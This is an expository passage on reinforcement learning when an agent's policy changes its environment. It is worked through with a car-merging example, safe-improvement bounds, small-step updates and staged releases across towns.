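Every method that learns from mistakes assumes that the agent can recover from them. Wang and Si give an example in which it can't. The agent's first action puts it permanently in a state that gives a reward of either 1 or 0 per step, and the action that leads to the better state under one of the two possible kernels leads to the worse state under the other. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least half the achievable reward under one of the kernels.

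Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask when learning is possible if the environment may depend on everything the agent has done. Their answer therefore covers drivers with long memories. They define two conditions:

- An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still come as close as before to the best average reward, again and again.
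- It is value-stable if, after $k$ bad actions, an agent that knew the environment could catch up with one that had always acted well, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$.

For any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy provably achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. The policy acts on one hypothesis about the environment and regularly tries others under which it could earn more, each for long enough to test whether it does. If the environments are only recoverable, a policy can get close to the best average infinitely often, but may fall further below it in between.

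Which conditions hold at the merge depends on how long drivers take to lose their habits. If they lose them within a month, however long the car has been waiting, the environment is value-stable. If forgetting takes half as long as the habit has lasted, the loss grows in proportion to $k$, and the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. If drivers never forget, it may not be recoverable. For such cases, Ryabko and Hutter define a fallback goal, which is the best average still achievable after the worst possible history. If a crash ends all reward, that value is zero, so any policy meets the goal.

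Their theorem also requires the real environment to belong to the class. It describes only the long run, and the policy may not find the right hypothesis within a driver's lifetime.

### Updates that change the environment

Recent data show how drivers respond to the current policy, not how they will respond to the next one. Suppose again that $q=0.2+0.4\theta$, where $\theta$ is the waiting rate. In the trial where the car waited at a tenth of its merges, always waiting appeared to earn 0.76 per merge, compared with 0.6 for the detour. With enough data, a safe-improvement test would approve a switch to always waiting, even though it would earn only 0.4 per merge once drivers had responded.

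*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* introduces OPEN, a method for estimating how a policy's performance in one period affects its performance in the next. OPEN could learn that a week of waiting makes drivers pushier the following week, if the rule linking the two stays the same. It cannot predict how drivers will respond to an announcement they have never heard.

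Another option is to require a larger improvement over the baseline, as *InvEvolve* (2026) does for inventory policies that language models write. It tests each candidate by replaying recorded data and raises the required improvement by an allowance for the worst mismatch between replay and deployment. Any candidate that passes will do no worse than the baseline in deployment, as long as the allowance and the confidence bounds hold.

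The same idea gives a simple rule at the merge. Let $A$ be the measured advantage of waiting over the detour, and suppose $q$ rises by at most $L$ for each unit of $\theta$. Raising the waiting rate from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ changes the reward by at least

$$(\theta-\theta_0)\,(A-L\theta)$$

so the update is safe if $\theta\le A/L$. With $A=0.16$ and $L=0.4$, the car can safely wait at up to 40% of its merges, and the test rejects always waiting. If the designers can only be sure that $L$ is at most 0.8, the limit is 20%. Even this cautious bound allows some improvement, but the designers must still justify $L$ with something other than data from the old policy.

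### Small steps and staged release

Small steps avoid the cycle that full retraining produces. Suppose the designers start from the detour and change the waiting rate by 0.05 at a time, keeping each change only if the car's reward rises. The result depends on when they measure the reward.

| Update rule | Waiting rate | Long-run reward per merge |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining after drivers settle | Alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
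| Small steps, measured before drivers respond | Rises to 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Small steps, measured after drivers settle | Rises to 0.25 | 0.625 |

When the car moves from 25% to 30%, it earns 0.63 while $q$ is still 0.3, so the change looks like an improvement. After drivers adjust, it earns 0.624, slightly less than it did at 25%. Designers who measure before drivers adjust will therefore keep raising the percentage past the optimum until they reach the stable policy.

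Waiting for drivers to settle after each step slows adaptation. If they take three months, reaching 25% and testing one further step takes 18 months. If drivers never respond, a policy that always waits would have earned 0.8 from the start, and reaching that policy in steps of 0.05 takes five years, at an average loss of about 0.1 per merge. Small steps also produce small differences, which are hard to measure. For the gap between 0.625 and 0.624 to be twice its standard error, the designers need about 484,000 merges at each rate. They lose little by stopping early, however, because the two rates earn almost the same.

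Drift can also hide the response to a policy change. Changing the waiting rate by one step of 0.05 moves $q$ by only 0.02, while traffic could move it by 0.15 in the three months it takes to measure $q$. A staged release across towns can separate the two effects. Suppose the car waits at 25% of merges in two similar towns, and the designers raise the rate to 50% in one of them. If $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.45 there and from 0.3 to 0.35 in the other, drift accounts for 0.05 of the trial town's increase and the response for 0.10. Cars in the trial town earn less during the test, at 0.575 per merge compared with about 0.61 in the other town. The comparison requires the towns to have the same drift and few drivers in common.

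When many drivers share a threshold, small steps can't prevent $q$ from jumping, but they limit how much reward the car loses. If $q$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 as the waiting rate goes from 50% to 55%, the car then earns 0.49 per merge, instead of the 0.4 it would earn by always waiting.

The size of the step matters most when drivers never lose a habit. Suppose $q$ depends on the highest waiting rate the car has ever used. If the designers deploy a car that always waits, even once, $q$ stays at 0.6 permanently, and no later policy can earn more than 0.6. If they raise the waiting rate in small steps and overshoot to 30%, $q$ stays at 0.32 and the car can still earn 0.624.
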